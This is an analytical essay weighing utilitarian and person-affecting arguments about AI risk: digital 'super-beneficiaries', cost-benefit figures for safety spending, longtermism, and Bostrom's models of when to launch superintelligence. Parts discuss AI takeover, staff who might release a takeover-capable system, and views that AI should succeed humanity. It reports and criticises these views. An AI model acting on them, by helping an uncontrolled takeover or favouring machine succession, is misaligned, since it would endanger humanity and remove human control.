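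The writer doubted that most people care much about the species, and imagined a choice between two futures. In one, everyone has another 100 years in utopia, then dies painlessly and leaves the world to conscious aliens. In the other, everyone has two hellish years, then dies in pain and leaves the world to a new set of humans. The writer expected most people to choose the aliens. They probably would, but this shows only that they wouldn't endure that much for the survival of the species. They might still sacrifice a good deal for it.

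I think the most useful reply for a utilitarian is that a takeover could close off better futures. AI systems that seized power might keep it forever. If humans stay in charge, they can find out whether machines are conscious and create happy ones later. If the future lasts a billion years, taking a thousand of them to settle the question gives up about a millionth of its value. A utilitarian who expects AI systems to have better lives than ours could therefore still oppose an accidental takeover in the next decade. But this argument applies only while humans have something left to find out, and only if they would use the time well. If a utilitarian had already established that replacing humans was best, the argument would be no reason to object.

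### Super-beneficiaries

There are reasons to think machines could have much better lives than people. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) calls a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined "utility monsters" that gain far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. He meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require us all to sacrifice ourselves to the monster.

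Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could outdo us. Some are about needing fewer resources. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Faster hardware might also fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

Others are about the quality of experience. Natural selection would have favored pains more intense than pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, and no single meal can improve them nearly as much. An engineer could design a mind whose pleasures were as strong as our worst pains. For utilitarians who care about satisfying preferences, a designer could build minds that want only something that is already true, such as that the universe contains at least fourteen stars.

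*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, argues that the paper mixes up two ideas. The paper defines a super-beneficiary by how well an individual turns resources into its own wellbeing, but one of the nine ways it lists for digital minds to qualify is by reproducing quickly and outnumbering us. A billion ordinary minds might together outweigh humanity even if none of them was a super-beneficiary. This is a fair point about the definition, but it matters less to a total utilitarian, who adds up wellbeing regardless of how many individuals it belongs to.

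Shulman and Bostrom write that once super-beneficiaries exist, the simple utilitarian conclusion is that we should give them everything and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". On views that value creating good new lives, failing to create super-beneficiaries might even be an existential catastrophe. So a total utilitarian could think that a future kept entirely for humans had gone terribly wrong, even if it had no wars or disasters.

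Shulman and Bostrom don't endorse the simple conclusion, and they warn that a naive way of respecting digital minds could be disastrous for humanity. They compare three ways of dividing resources: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They estimate that a total utilitarian would find the third option about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it might be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. If the world had a million times its present resources, humanity's 0.01% would be a hundred times what we have now.

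Humanity's 0.01% share of the resources is the same size as the reduction in extinction risk from the example programme. In a future worth 10<sup>16</sup> lives, each is worth 10<sup>12</sup> lives. A strict total utilitarian who thinks the programme enormously important because it saves a trillion lives can't call humanity's share a trivial concession, and needs some further reason to grant it.

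Shulman and Bostrom offer several reasons for a utilitarian to protect humanity, including the chance that utilitarianism is mistaken and the benefits of avoiding conflict. If a promise to look after humans raised the chance of the whole future going well by more than about 0.01 percentage points, it would be worth making on utilitarian grounds. Such reasons can be good ones, but they depend on the circumstances. Humans might also struggle to enforce the promise once digital minds vastly outnumbered them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest designing most of these minds to want to uphold it, and consider at length whether that would be ethical.

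They also argue that people who reject utilitarianism would face some of the same problems. If a government accepted digital minds as citizens and paid every citizen a basic income, minds that could copy themselves quickly would soon exhaust the budget. In a democracy, they could also outvote everyone else. The government would have to restrict their reproduction or give humans special treatment, and either might look like unjust discrimination. An economy of digital minds could also be cruel if companies routinely deleted obsolete minds to make room for more profitable ones.

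### Utilitarians in AI companies

*Suicidal Compassion* uses this reasoning to argue that utilitarians at AI companies are a danger to humanity. Its moral argument is that if AI systems become sentient and can produce more pleasure per watt than humans can, total utilitarianism requires spending every watt on them, even if people die as a result. This follows from the theory, as Shulman and Bostrom agree.

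The essay is less fair to their paper. It presents them as philosophers who seem comfortable with surrendering the future to AI, and quotes their statement that total wellbeing would be much greater in a world populated by super-beneficiaries. In the paper, that statement is about the amount of wellbeing, and Shulman and Bostrom soon add that focusing entirely on either side's interests could have dire consequences for the other. The essay does report the 0.01% share, but says that leaving humans in a "terrarium" still shows what utilitarians prioritize. That is a reasonable suspicion about a strict total utilitarian, though the paper's reasons for compromise include doubts about total utilitarianism itself.

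The practical argument doesn't require anyone to want humans to die out. In the essay's scenario, the public votes to keep people in control of AI. Utilitarian employees might think this mistake would deprive future AI systems of an enormous amount of happiness, and release a system capable of taking over. They might hope that humans would survive but consider the risk worth taking. They would have to be very confident that the system was conscious and had good values, because otherwise releasing it would be wrong by their own theory. People have acted on worse reasoning, so the scenario isn't absurd, but the essay doesn't describe anyone who has tried this.

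The essay's evidence about named people is even weaker. Much of it is connections between Anthropic staff and founders of effective altruism, including shared houses and marriages. These connections don't show what the people believe, and the essay concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction.

The essay's better evidence of belief comes from published statements, but few of them are by utilitarians at AI companies. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher, has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Tom Davidson has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, though the essay acknowledges that he was comparing AI rule with rule by a single person, not with democracy. The essay connects both of them with Forethought, a think tank.

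Others want AI to replace us for reasons that have little to do with wellbeing. The computer scientist Rich Sutton calls succession to AI inevitable and says we shouldn't resist it. The essay classes him as an accelerationist, someone who values the growth of intelligence itself. It also counts Google co-founder Larry Page as one because he reportedly called digital life "the natural and desirable next step". Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* attributes the account of that remark to the physicist Max Tegmark, who recalled it from an argument at a birthday party in 2015.

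The only figures AI Frontiers gives for how common such views are come from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley. He estimates that about 10% of people working in AI are content for humanity to die out because machines will be morally better than us, and about 5% because machines will be fitter to survive. The essay doesn't explain how he reached these numbers, and it treats the 10% as evidence of utilitarian thinking. But someone could think AI morally superior because it would be wiser or more honest, without believing that only wellbeing matters. If both estimates are right, at least 85% or so of people working in AI hold neither view.

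Informal testimony supports the idea that a minority holds these views. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says the people who think we should get out of AI's way are few but very influential, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Neither says how many of these people are utilitarians. Researchers could anonymously survey AI company employees about how much extra risk of human extinction they would accept for a happier universe, and whether their answer would change if most of the happiness belonged to machines.

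The forum post about the essay, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, attributes the essay to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and praises it for explaining clearly what critics fear. Several replies are less favorable. One commenter says that effective altruists are, at least outwardly, almost obsessed with preventing human extinction. The commenter also objects that the essay assumes impartiality must be wrong because it leads to a conclusion people dislike, and adds that slave owners would have disliked impartiality's conclusions too.

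The essay's alternative to utilitarianism is "Eigenism", the view that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. The essay presents it as close to common sense, and it does explain why parents may put their own children first. But a commenter worries that people feel more connected to others of their own sex or race, and asks whether the theory would justify favouring them. Eigenism might also fail to protect humans from AI. Shulman and Bostrom had already pointed out in 2020 that we may come to have closer ties with the AI systems we work with than with strangers on the other side of the world.

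Even if Eigenism is wrong, the essay makes it hard to treat fear of AI as a by-product of utilitarianism. It warns that AI could soon be capable of causing human extinction, and objects to utilitarianism because utilitarianism doesn't guarantee that we should prevent this. Torres, a critic of longtermism who doubts the doomers' predictions, still wants people to guard against catastrophes that could wipe us out, because of the suffering and death they would cause. The example programme assumes the danger is real, so Eigenists and Torres could both support it without first finding out whether machines would be happier than we are. On a person-affecting view, the programme's cost per life saved stays the same however good the AI future would be.

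## What safety spending is worth to people alive today

If only people alive today count, the example programme costs $12,500 per expected life saved. Whether that is a good price depends on who is paying and what else they could buy. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* makes the popular claim that curbing existential risk seems important even without "big philosophy ideas", but that doesn't show that the next dollar is best spent on it.

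### How a government prices a small risk

Governments already put a price on small risks of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $7 million the value of a statistical life, though it doesn't mean anyone would agree to die for that amount. US agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs.

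Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They propose a ten-year package of US spending against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and expect it to cost less than $400 billion. They think it would lower the chance of such a catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the world will have fewer than 9 billion people, each American's chance of dying in the catastrophe would be at least 5/9. The rest is arithmetic:

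0.1 points × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 points off each American's risk of death

330,000,000 × 0.00055 = 181,500 expected American lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> ≈ $646 billion

The last step discounts the benefit. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets nothing back for ten years. They discount at 7% a year, the highest rate in the official guidance they cite. They are also cautious in using $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021. The benefits are over 20 times the cost with the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider a better estimate.

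Shulman and Thornley calculate that Americans alive in 2025 would receive about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035. Those Americans' share of the $646 billion benefit is about $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. The calculation excludes deaths in other countries, so even a government that cared about neither foreigners nor future generations would have reason to pay.

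The weakest part of this argument is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit our evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the estimate easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. The estimate has some room for error, since the package would break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points.

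The size of the risk matters mainly because it limits how much any package could remove. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a total of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. On those estimates, the package's reduction of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk. If the true risk for the decade were 0.05%, no package could reduce it by that much.

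Ord's figures, from 2020, are now old, as are Carlsmith's and the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Shulman and Thornley also cite. The median answer for AI in that survey was 5%. A larger survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, published in 2024, had medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These results give no sign that experts have become less worried, but opinions about the total danger don't show how much of it falls in the next ten years.

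### AI's part of the package

Shulman and Thornley itemize costs of $319.6 billion, of which only up to $10 billion, or 3%, is for AI safety and governance. About $176 billion is for the biodefence programme in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, extended to ten years. Another $122 billion is for a network that would monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens.

The historical record also supports the pandemic measures. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. This argument doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so a reader could consistently accept nearly all of the package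 and reject the AI work.

On the other hand, the AI work is cheap enough that it wouldn't have to achieve much. If reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, $10 billion of spending would break even by reducing it by about 0.0015 points, or 1 in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate the effect of the AI work separately. They do say the world was spending less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, which suggests that some good opportunities had gone unfunded, but that figure is an estimate for 2020.

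### The example programme as American policy

The example programme costs the same $10 billion, and we can put it through the same test. Suppose that the United States pays for all of it and counts only American lives:

330,000,000 × 0.0001 = 33,000 expected American lives

33,000 × $7 million = $231 billion

$231 billion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> ≈ $117 billion

Each American pays about $30 for protection worth about $356, almost 12 times the cost. The programme would still pass a cost-benefit test if the government valued a year of healthy life at only $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often cite and that Shulman and Thornley consider out of date. The benefit would then be about $37 billion.

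If the programme lowered the risk by a tenth of the stipulated amount, it would barely pass, with a benefit of $11.7 billion. It would break even at a reduction of about 0.00085 points. That is lower than the figure for AI work in Shulman and Thornley's package because the catastrophe in the example would kill everyone, while their definition includes events that leave almost half of humanity alive.

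The result also depends on when the danger arrives. If the programme prevented a catastrophe 50 years from now instead of ten, the benefit at a 7% discount rate would fall to less than $8 billion, and the programme would no longer be worth its cost. At 3% the benefit would still be about $53 billion, but many of the people saved would be people who haven't been born yet. Someone who gives no weight to future generations therefore has much more reason to pay if AI is dangerous soon, while the date matters less to a longtermist.

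A smaller country, with 10 million people who valued their safety as Americans do, would get a benefit worth only $3.6 billion, so it should refuse to pay for the programme alone, even though the programme would save just as many people worldwide. Several countries could solve this by sharing the cost. The problem is worse for individuals. Shulman and Thornley point out that anyone who works for a safer world bears a large part of the burden of that work and gets a tiny part of the benefit.

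Passing a cost-benefit test also doesn't make a project the top priority. A government that follows cost-benefit analysis should fund every project whose benefits exceed its costs, as far as its budget allows, and a new safety rule for lorries might pass too. Shulman and Thornley say their package would save American lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental regulations, which is a reason to move AI safety up a government's list, but not to put it at the top.

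### How much a whole country should spend

The calculations so far are for deciding whether to fund a project with a known price. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Jones asks how large the total budget should be. He starts by valuing a life at $10 million, which implies that a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than annual US GDP per person. He compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, although he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

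In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of the period. Spending more on safety makes them poorer now but more likely to enjoy the rest of their life. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious figure. He sets the risk at 1% and the value of an average American's remaining life at 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, so the average American should spend a little under 2% of their income on reducing the risk.

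For the full version, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years, that no amount of money could remove more than half of it, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Future generations get no weight. In this baseline case, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If the risk is 0.5%, the share falls to 8.3%.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. The optimal share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in 33%, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told him that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

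However, the percentages are hard to reconcile with the value Jones places on a life. At $85,000 of GDP per person, spending 15.8% of it each year for ten years costs each American about $134,000. In the baseline case this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to treat ten years of spending as if it reduced consumption for one year.

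A simpler calculation gives the same result. Jones estimates that eliminating all of the removable risk would be worth about 0.6 of a year's GDP. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that risk, a benefit worth only 0.3 of a year's GDP. Even the first dollars would return less than they cost, so on these assumptions the best budget would be zero. If the risk were 5% instead of 1%, the same spending would bring a benefit worth 1.5 years' GDP, and a large budget would make sense. Jones may therefore be right that the budget should be large, but only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective than in his baseline.

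Jones's baseline assumes that spending does very little to reduce the risk. At that rate, $10 billion would lower the risk by roughly 0.0001 percentage points, a hundredth of what the example programme achieves. It would save about 330 American lives in expectation. At the government's lower figure for the value of a life, those lives are worth $2.3 billion before discounting, so the programme would cost more than its benefits are worth. The first $10 billion might do much more good per dollar than a budget of trillions does on average, but Jones's formula makes little allowance for this.

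### The same money spent on malaria

A donor who cares equally about everyone alive has to ask a harder question than whether benefits exceed costs, because the same money could save people in other ways. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, a page last updated in September 2025, lists the four programmes that this charity evaluator considers the best it has found. For its grants in 2022–2024, it estimates an average cost per life saved of:

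- $3,500 for vitamin A supplements
- $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine
- $4,500 for cash payments that encourage parents in northern Nigeria to vaccinate their babies
- $5,500 for bednets

The figure for bednets is higher than the $4,000 that Greaves and MacAskill used in 2021, but all four programmes still save a life for far less than $12,500. At these prices, $10 billion would save between 1.8 and 2.9 million people, compared with 800,000 for the example programme. Costs vary from place to place, and in a podcast about vitamin A, GiveWell put them between $1,000 and $8,500 per life, which is still below the example programme's cost.

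The comparison may overstate the programme's relative value, because people saved from malaria would probably gain more years of life. Malaria mostly kills children under five. If a child saved from malaria gains 60 years and the average person saved from AI gains 40, the programme costs about $310 per year of life, while a charity that saves a life for $4,500 costs $75. The evidence for malaria charities is also much stronger, because GiveWell relies on many high-quality studies of nets and malaria medicine, while the programme's effect is only assumed.

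The programme costs $1 billion a year, and few donors have ever offered charities like these that much. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a one-off surge that would nearly double what the funder had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade. If someone added another billion every year, the charities would run out of their cheapest opportunities. But the cost of saving a life with bednets would have to more than double before the programme became better value.

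So the same programme is good value for the US government but a poor choice for an impartial donor, because the government will pay $7 million or more to save an American. That is over a thousand times what it costs to save a child through GiveWell's charities. This kind of cost-benefit analysis measures what citizens would pay for their own safety, not whether the money would save more strangers elsewhere. A purely selfish American should want the government to choose AI safety over bednets, since he is unlikely to die of malaria.

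How the programme fares under each test depends on what $10 billion can achieve:

| Reduction in risk for $10 billion | Cost per life worldwide | Discounted value to Americans | Passes the US test? | Cheaper than GiveWell's charities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $125 | $11.7 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 points | $1,250 | $1.17 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| 0.01 points (example programme) | $12,500 | $117 billion | Yes | No |
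| 0.001 points | $125,000 | $11.7 billion | Barely | No |
| 0.0001 points (roughly Jones's baseline) | $1.25 million | $1.2 billion | No | No |

Between about 0.00085 and 0.023 points, the programme passes the government's test but costs more per life than any of the four charities. The stipulated figure is well inside this wide range.

### Whether AI safety needs longtermism

Many people who work on AI risk say they can make their case without mentioning distant generations. Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, complained that effective altruists often began their case with the moral status of people in the year 30,000. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, now several years old, that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If she was right, unaligned AI might kill readers under about 50 and everyone they know, and he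 thought that saying so would get people's attention far better than discussing the distant future.

Alexander also claimed that longtermists and thoughtful "short-termists" rarely disagree in practice. He calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 present lives, which charities like those GiveWell recommends could save for $30 million. Longtermism would make a difference if the best available safety work cost more than $30 million for the same chance. He doubted this, because he thought $30 million could probably buy a much better chance.

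The example programme doesn't meet this standard, because it costs $100 million for each one-in-a-million chance, over three times Alexander's limit. His claim that the two philosophies agree therefore depends on an estimate of what safety work achieves, for which he offers little support.

MacAskill replied to Alexander that any such agreement is "very fragile" because it could disappear as more money goes into reducing the risk, or if AI progress slows and the danger no longer seems close. He also worried that people who care only about the present might decide that AI's benefits to them outweigh the risk, and try to speed up its development. He still believed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years.

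In July 2022 a pseudonymous writer, a 23-year-old man in Britain, tried to make the personal danger more vivid. He combined Cotra's forecast with Carlsmith's estimate of the risk, which is 7.9% if advanced AI arrives. He calculated that over the next 30 years he had a 3.7% chance of dying because of AI and a 5.3% chance of dying from everything else. If he died within those 30 years, there was a 41% chance that AI would be the cause.

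A commenter pointed out that the 3.7% wrongly included cases in which the writer died of something else before AI could kill him. Correcting this makes little difference. He had only a 5.3% chance of dying of something else first, so the risk from AI is still at least about 3.5%. The commenter also made a more serious objection, which was that people who die young are unusually likely to have died in a bus accident and unlikely to have died of Alzheimer's, but this is no reason for a young person to care more about buses than about Alzheimer's.

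The writer conceded that the estimates were probably high, because the people who made them were already inclined to take AI risk seriously. He also agreed that the danger to himself wasn't a good selfish reason to work on AI safety, since one person can do so little about it. He didn't think his numbers were enough to make AI the top cause on a person-affecting view, because that also depends on how much the work reduces the risk. The example programme would lower his own risk from 3.7% to 3.69%. He expected AI to come first if people valued the long-term future at perhaps two to ten times the present.

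Others in this debate stressed diminishing returns. One commenter guessed that $10 billion might currently lower existential risk by one percentage point, which would save present lives about 20 times more cheaply than GiveWell's charities. But the next point might cost $100 billion or more, which would remove most of that advantage. He expected the world to spend at least tens of billions on the problem over the coming decades, and thought additional donations might then do only a tenth or a hundredth as much good as the first billion. Someone who cared only about people alive today could reasonably give to bednets instead.

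The popular claim is therefore right about governments if safety work is at least a tenth as effective as the example programme. A country as large and rich as the United States should pay for such work to protect its own citizens. The claim is much less secure for donors who want to save as many living people as possible, because they would need evidence that safety work is two to four times as effective as the programme.

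However, a modest concern for future generations would close the gap. In one variation of his model, Jones counts a single future generation as large as the present one, and gives each of its members twice the weight of a living adult because they have their whole lives ahead of them. This triples the value of survival, so the example programme would cost the equivalent of about $4,200 per present life, which is within GiveWell's range. Many people who have never heard of longtermism care that much about whether there will be another generation.

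### Whether the longtermist argument overshoots

Shulman and Thornley are more sympathetic to longtermism than their calculations might suggest, but they don't think democratic governments can use its best-known argument to set policy. They say it "overshoots", because it supports spending more on safety but would also support imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk.

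A government that valued each of the 10<sup>12</sup> future lives in Bostrom's sum at $7 million should be willing to pay $7 quintillion, more than 200,000 times the GDP of the United States, for the example programme's 0.01-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley warn longtermists not to combine their own count of lives with a government's price per life.

They give examples of what a strong longtermist government might do with less absurd sums. It could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that carry even a very small risk. It could build underground colonies whose residents would stay cut off from the world and train to rebuild civilization. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut things like pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would soon remove it from office.

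Shulman and Thornley think longtermists can get most of what they want from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The best ways of reducing existential risk would pass a cost-benefit test, and the measures that fail it would add little, partly because safety measures make one another less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilization, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance alone cuts the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. Once a government has halved one, halving the other cuts it by only 0.25 points.

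Some projects would do almost nothing for people alive today, such as shelters from which a few survivors could restart civilization. For these, Shulman and Thornley would let governments count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. The US Department of Justice set a precedent by counting what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on shelters. Longtermists could try to persuade citizens to pay more, but Shulman and Thornley want them to commit to not pushing governments to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

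This is a sensible political compromise, but it doesn't settle the moral disagreement. Suppose the measures that fail the test would lower the risk by only another 0.001 percentage points. With 10<sup>16</sup> lives at stake, that is still 100 billion expected lives, and a strict total utilitarian would want to pay almost anything to save them. They could accept the compromise because demanding more would fail or cause a backlash, but they would still think the extra safety was important.

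Ord rejects the charge of overshooting. He says many moral views besides utilitarianism treat extinction as especially bad, and he sees no reason why they should all demand extreme sacrifices. Even someone who thinks people matter equally whenever they live can limit what the present generation must give up. Most of us believe people matter equally wherever they were born, but we don't conclude that a government may take everything its citizens own and send it abroad. Longtermists can also favor limits because they are unsure of their moral theory, object to coercion, or recognize what voters will accept.

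Ord adds that his own proposals were modest. In *The Precipice* he suggested that the world should spend at least a hundred times as much on existential risks, which would still be less than 0.1% of its income, and perhaps 1% in the longer term. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.13% of US GDP a year, so Ord's longer-term target is several times larger than their proposal, but still affordable.

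They replied that they were criticizing only the argument from the enormous number of future lives. They accept that other longtermist arguments don't demand too much, but say that a government can't use those arguments to decide how much a billion dollars must reduce risk to be worth spending. Ord seems right that longtermists can consistently stop short of extreme demands, but to do so they need a separate principle about how much a government may ask of people, which the utilitarian sum doesn't contain. Cost-benefit analysis does give the government a number, because it measures benefits by what living citizens would pay and leaves out people who don't exist yet.

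## Whether people alive today gain from delaying AI

Safety research costs a government money, but delaying AI may also lead to more deaths, because people will keep dying of cancer and old age while they wait for a technology that might cure both. A total utilitarian who expects 10<sup>16</sup> future lives can treat those deaths as a tiny loss by comparison. They matter far more if only people alive today count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long people alive today should be willing to wait on that assumption.

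The working paper surprised readers who knew him for the astronomical waste argument. He hasn't withdrawn that argument, but in this paper he adopts the person-affecting view to see where it leads, and leaves the impersonal view for later work. He also omits subjects he calls "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds. He thinks risky surgery is a better comparison for AI development than Russian roulette, which critics often use. A patient with severe heart disease might die during the operation, but will die without it.

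### The 97% result

Life expectancy worldwide is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom estimates that the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence. He supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that risk, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average.

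Now suppose that launching superintelligence today has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Even with a 90% chance of immediate death, the average person could expect 140 more years instead of 40.

The general version also allows for a change in how good life is. If m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> are the values of a year of life before and after, launching is better than never launching if:

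x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub> × m<sub>1</sub>)/(q<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>0</sub>)

The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how long people would live with superintelligence. If they would live another 60 years instead of 1,400, it would fall to 33%, or to 67% if each year were also twice as good. But 33% is well above Carlsmith's and Ord's estimates of the danger. If those estimates are right, people alive today would gain on average from superintelligence even if it did much less for medicine than Bostrom hopes.

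But this compares launching now with never launching, and most people who want a delay want it to last only until AI is safer.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. People who wait face a smaller risk when the launch comes, but some of them die first. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(m<sub>0</sub> + r)

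Here r is the rate at which the risk falls, which is about 0.105 if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. With Bostrom's death rates, people should launch when the risk falls to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year who would have survived an immediate launch.

In the model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. Faster progress shortens the delay because the risk soon becomes acceptable. If the risk halves every year, the best delay is 3.9 years. Very slow progress also shortens it, because waiting achieves too little. If research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch at once.

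Bostrom then adds three complications. The first is that people may care less about years that are further off, so he discounts them at 3% a year. At that rate, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years at full value, and 40 years are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in a choice between now and never therefore falls from 97% to 44%.

He also considers what happens if life after superintelligence is twice as good, which makes people more eager to launch. Finally, he counts each extra year for less the more years a person has. Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left, which suggests that they value a second 40 years less than the first. With a figure he takes from health economics and no discounting, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times.

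The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cover many combinations. These are the best delays when the risk falls by 10% a year, with each row adding one complication to the row above:

| Model | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
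| Life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years count for less | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

An earlier model by Jones shows why the last row matters. As Bostrom summarizes it, AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a utilitarian planner decides how long to keep using it. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it does so quickly, the planner should accept little risk, since someone with two houses gains little from a third and would lose everything by dying. But the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because a longer life is worth more to rich people than more possessions.

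Some of the delays in Bostrom's tables are short because he makes the simplifying assumption that people face the same risk of death every year. If they have 40 years left on average, 2.5% of them, or 200 million people, die each year. The real figure, which he also gives, is 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. Most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old, so far fewer would die during a short delay than in his model.

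With the real death rate of about 0.8%, Bostrom's formula implies that people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%. Starting from 20%, with progress of 10% a year, that takes about 11 years instead of eight months. The right delay is somewhat shorter, because the death rate will rise as today's population ages. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his exact numbers, and this difference is a good reason not to. The general pattern still holds, since even 11 years is far shorter than the delays that the astronomical waste argument allows.

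### Moving fast, then pausing

In these models people could launch superintelligence today, but in reality nobody yet knows how to build it. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time before developers can build it and any pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects such a pause to be especially useful, because researchers could test the actual system and get its help with their work. He thinks that after a year or so they would have made the easiest improvements and progress would slow.

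In one of his scenarios, developers are five years from building the system, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once they have it, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for the next twelve months. If the risk is 20% today, the best pause is about nine months, which puts the launch 5.8 years from now with a risk of about 9.4%.

If people could also speed up development and build the system immediately, the best choice in the model would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years before launch. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch is about 10.5%, only a little higher than without the speed-up, and the benefits arrive four and a half years sooner.

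Bostrom's advice to build the system quickly and then pause is dangerous if developers skip the pause, because they would then launch with the full 20% risk. He describes one kind of pause that needs no government, in which the leading company uses up its lead over its rivals to take extra precautions. But he says any lead a company has now is only a few months. Companies that race to build the system may find that none of them can slow down without falling behind.

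Bostrom lists many ways governments could make things worse by trying to stop the AI race. They might pause too early and find the public unwilling to pause again when it mattered. If they exempted military projects, the most dangerous work might continue in secret. Computer hardware could keep improving during a ban, so that AI advanced explosively once the ban ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, but some would worry a longtermist as much as anyone else.

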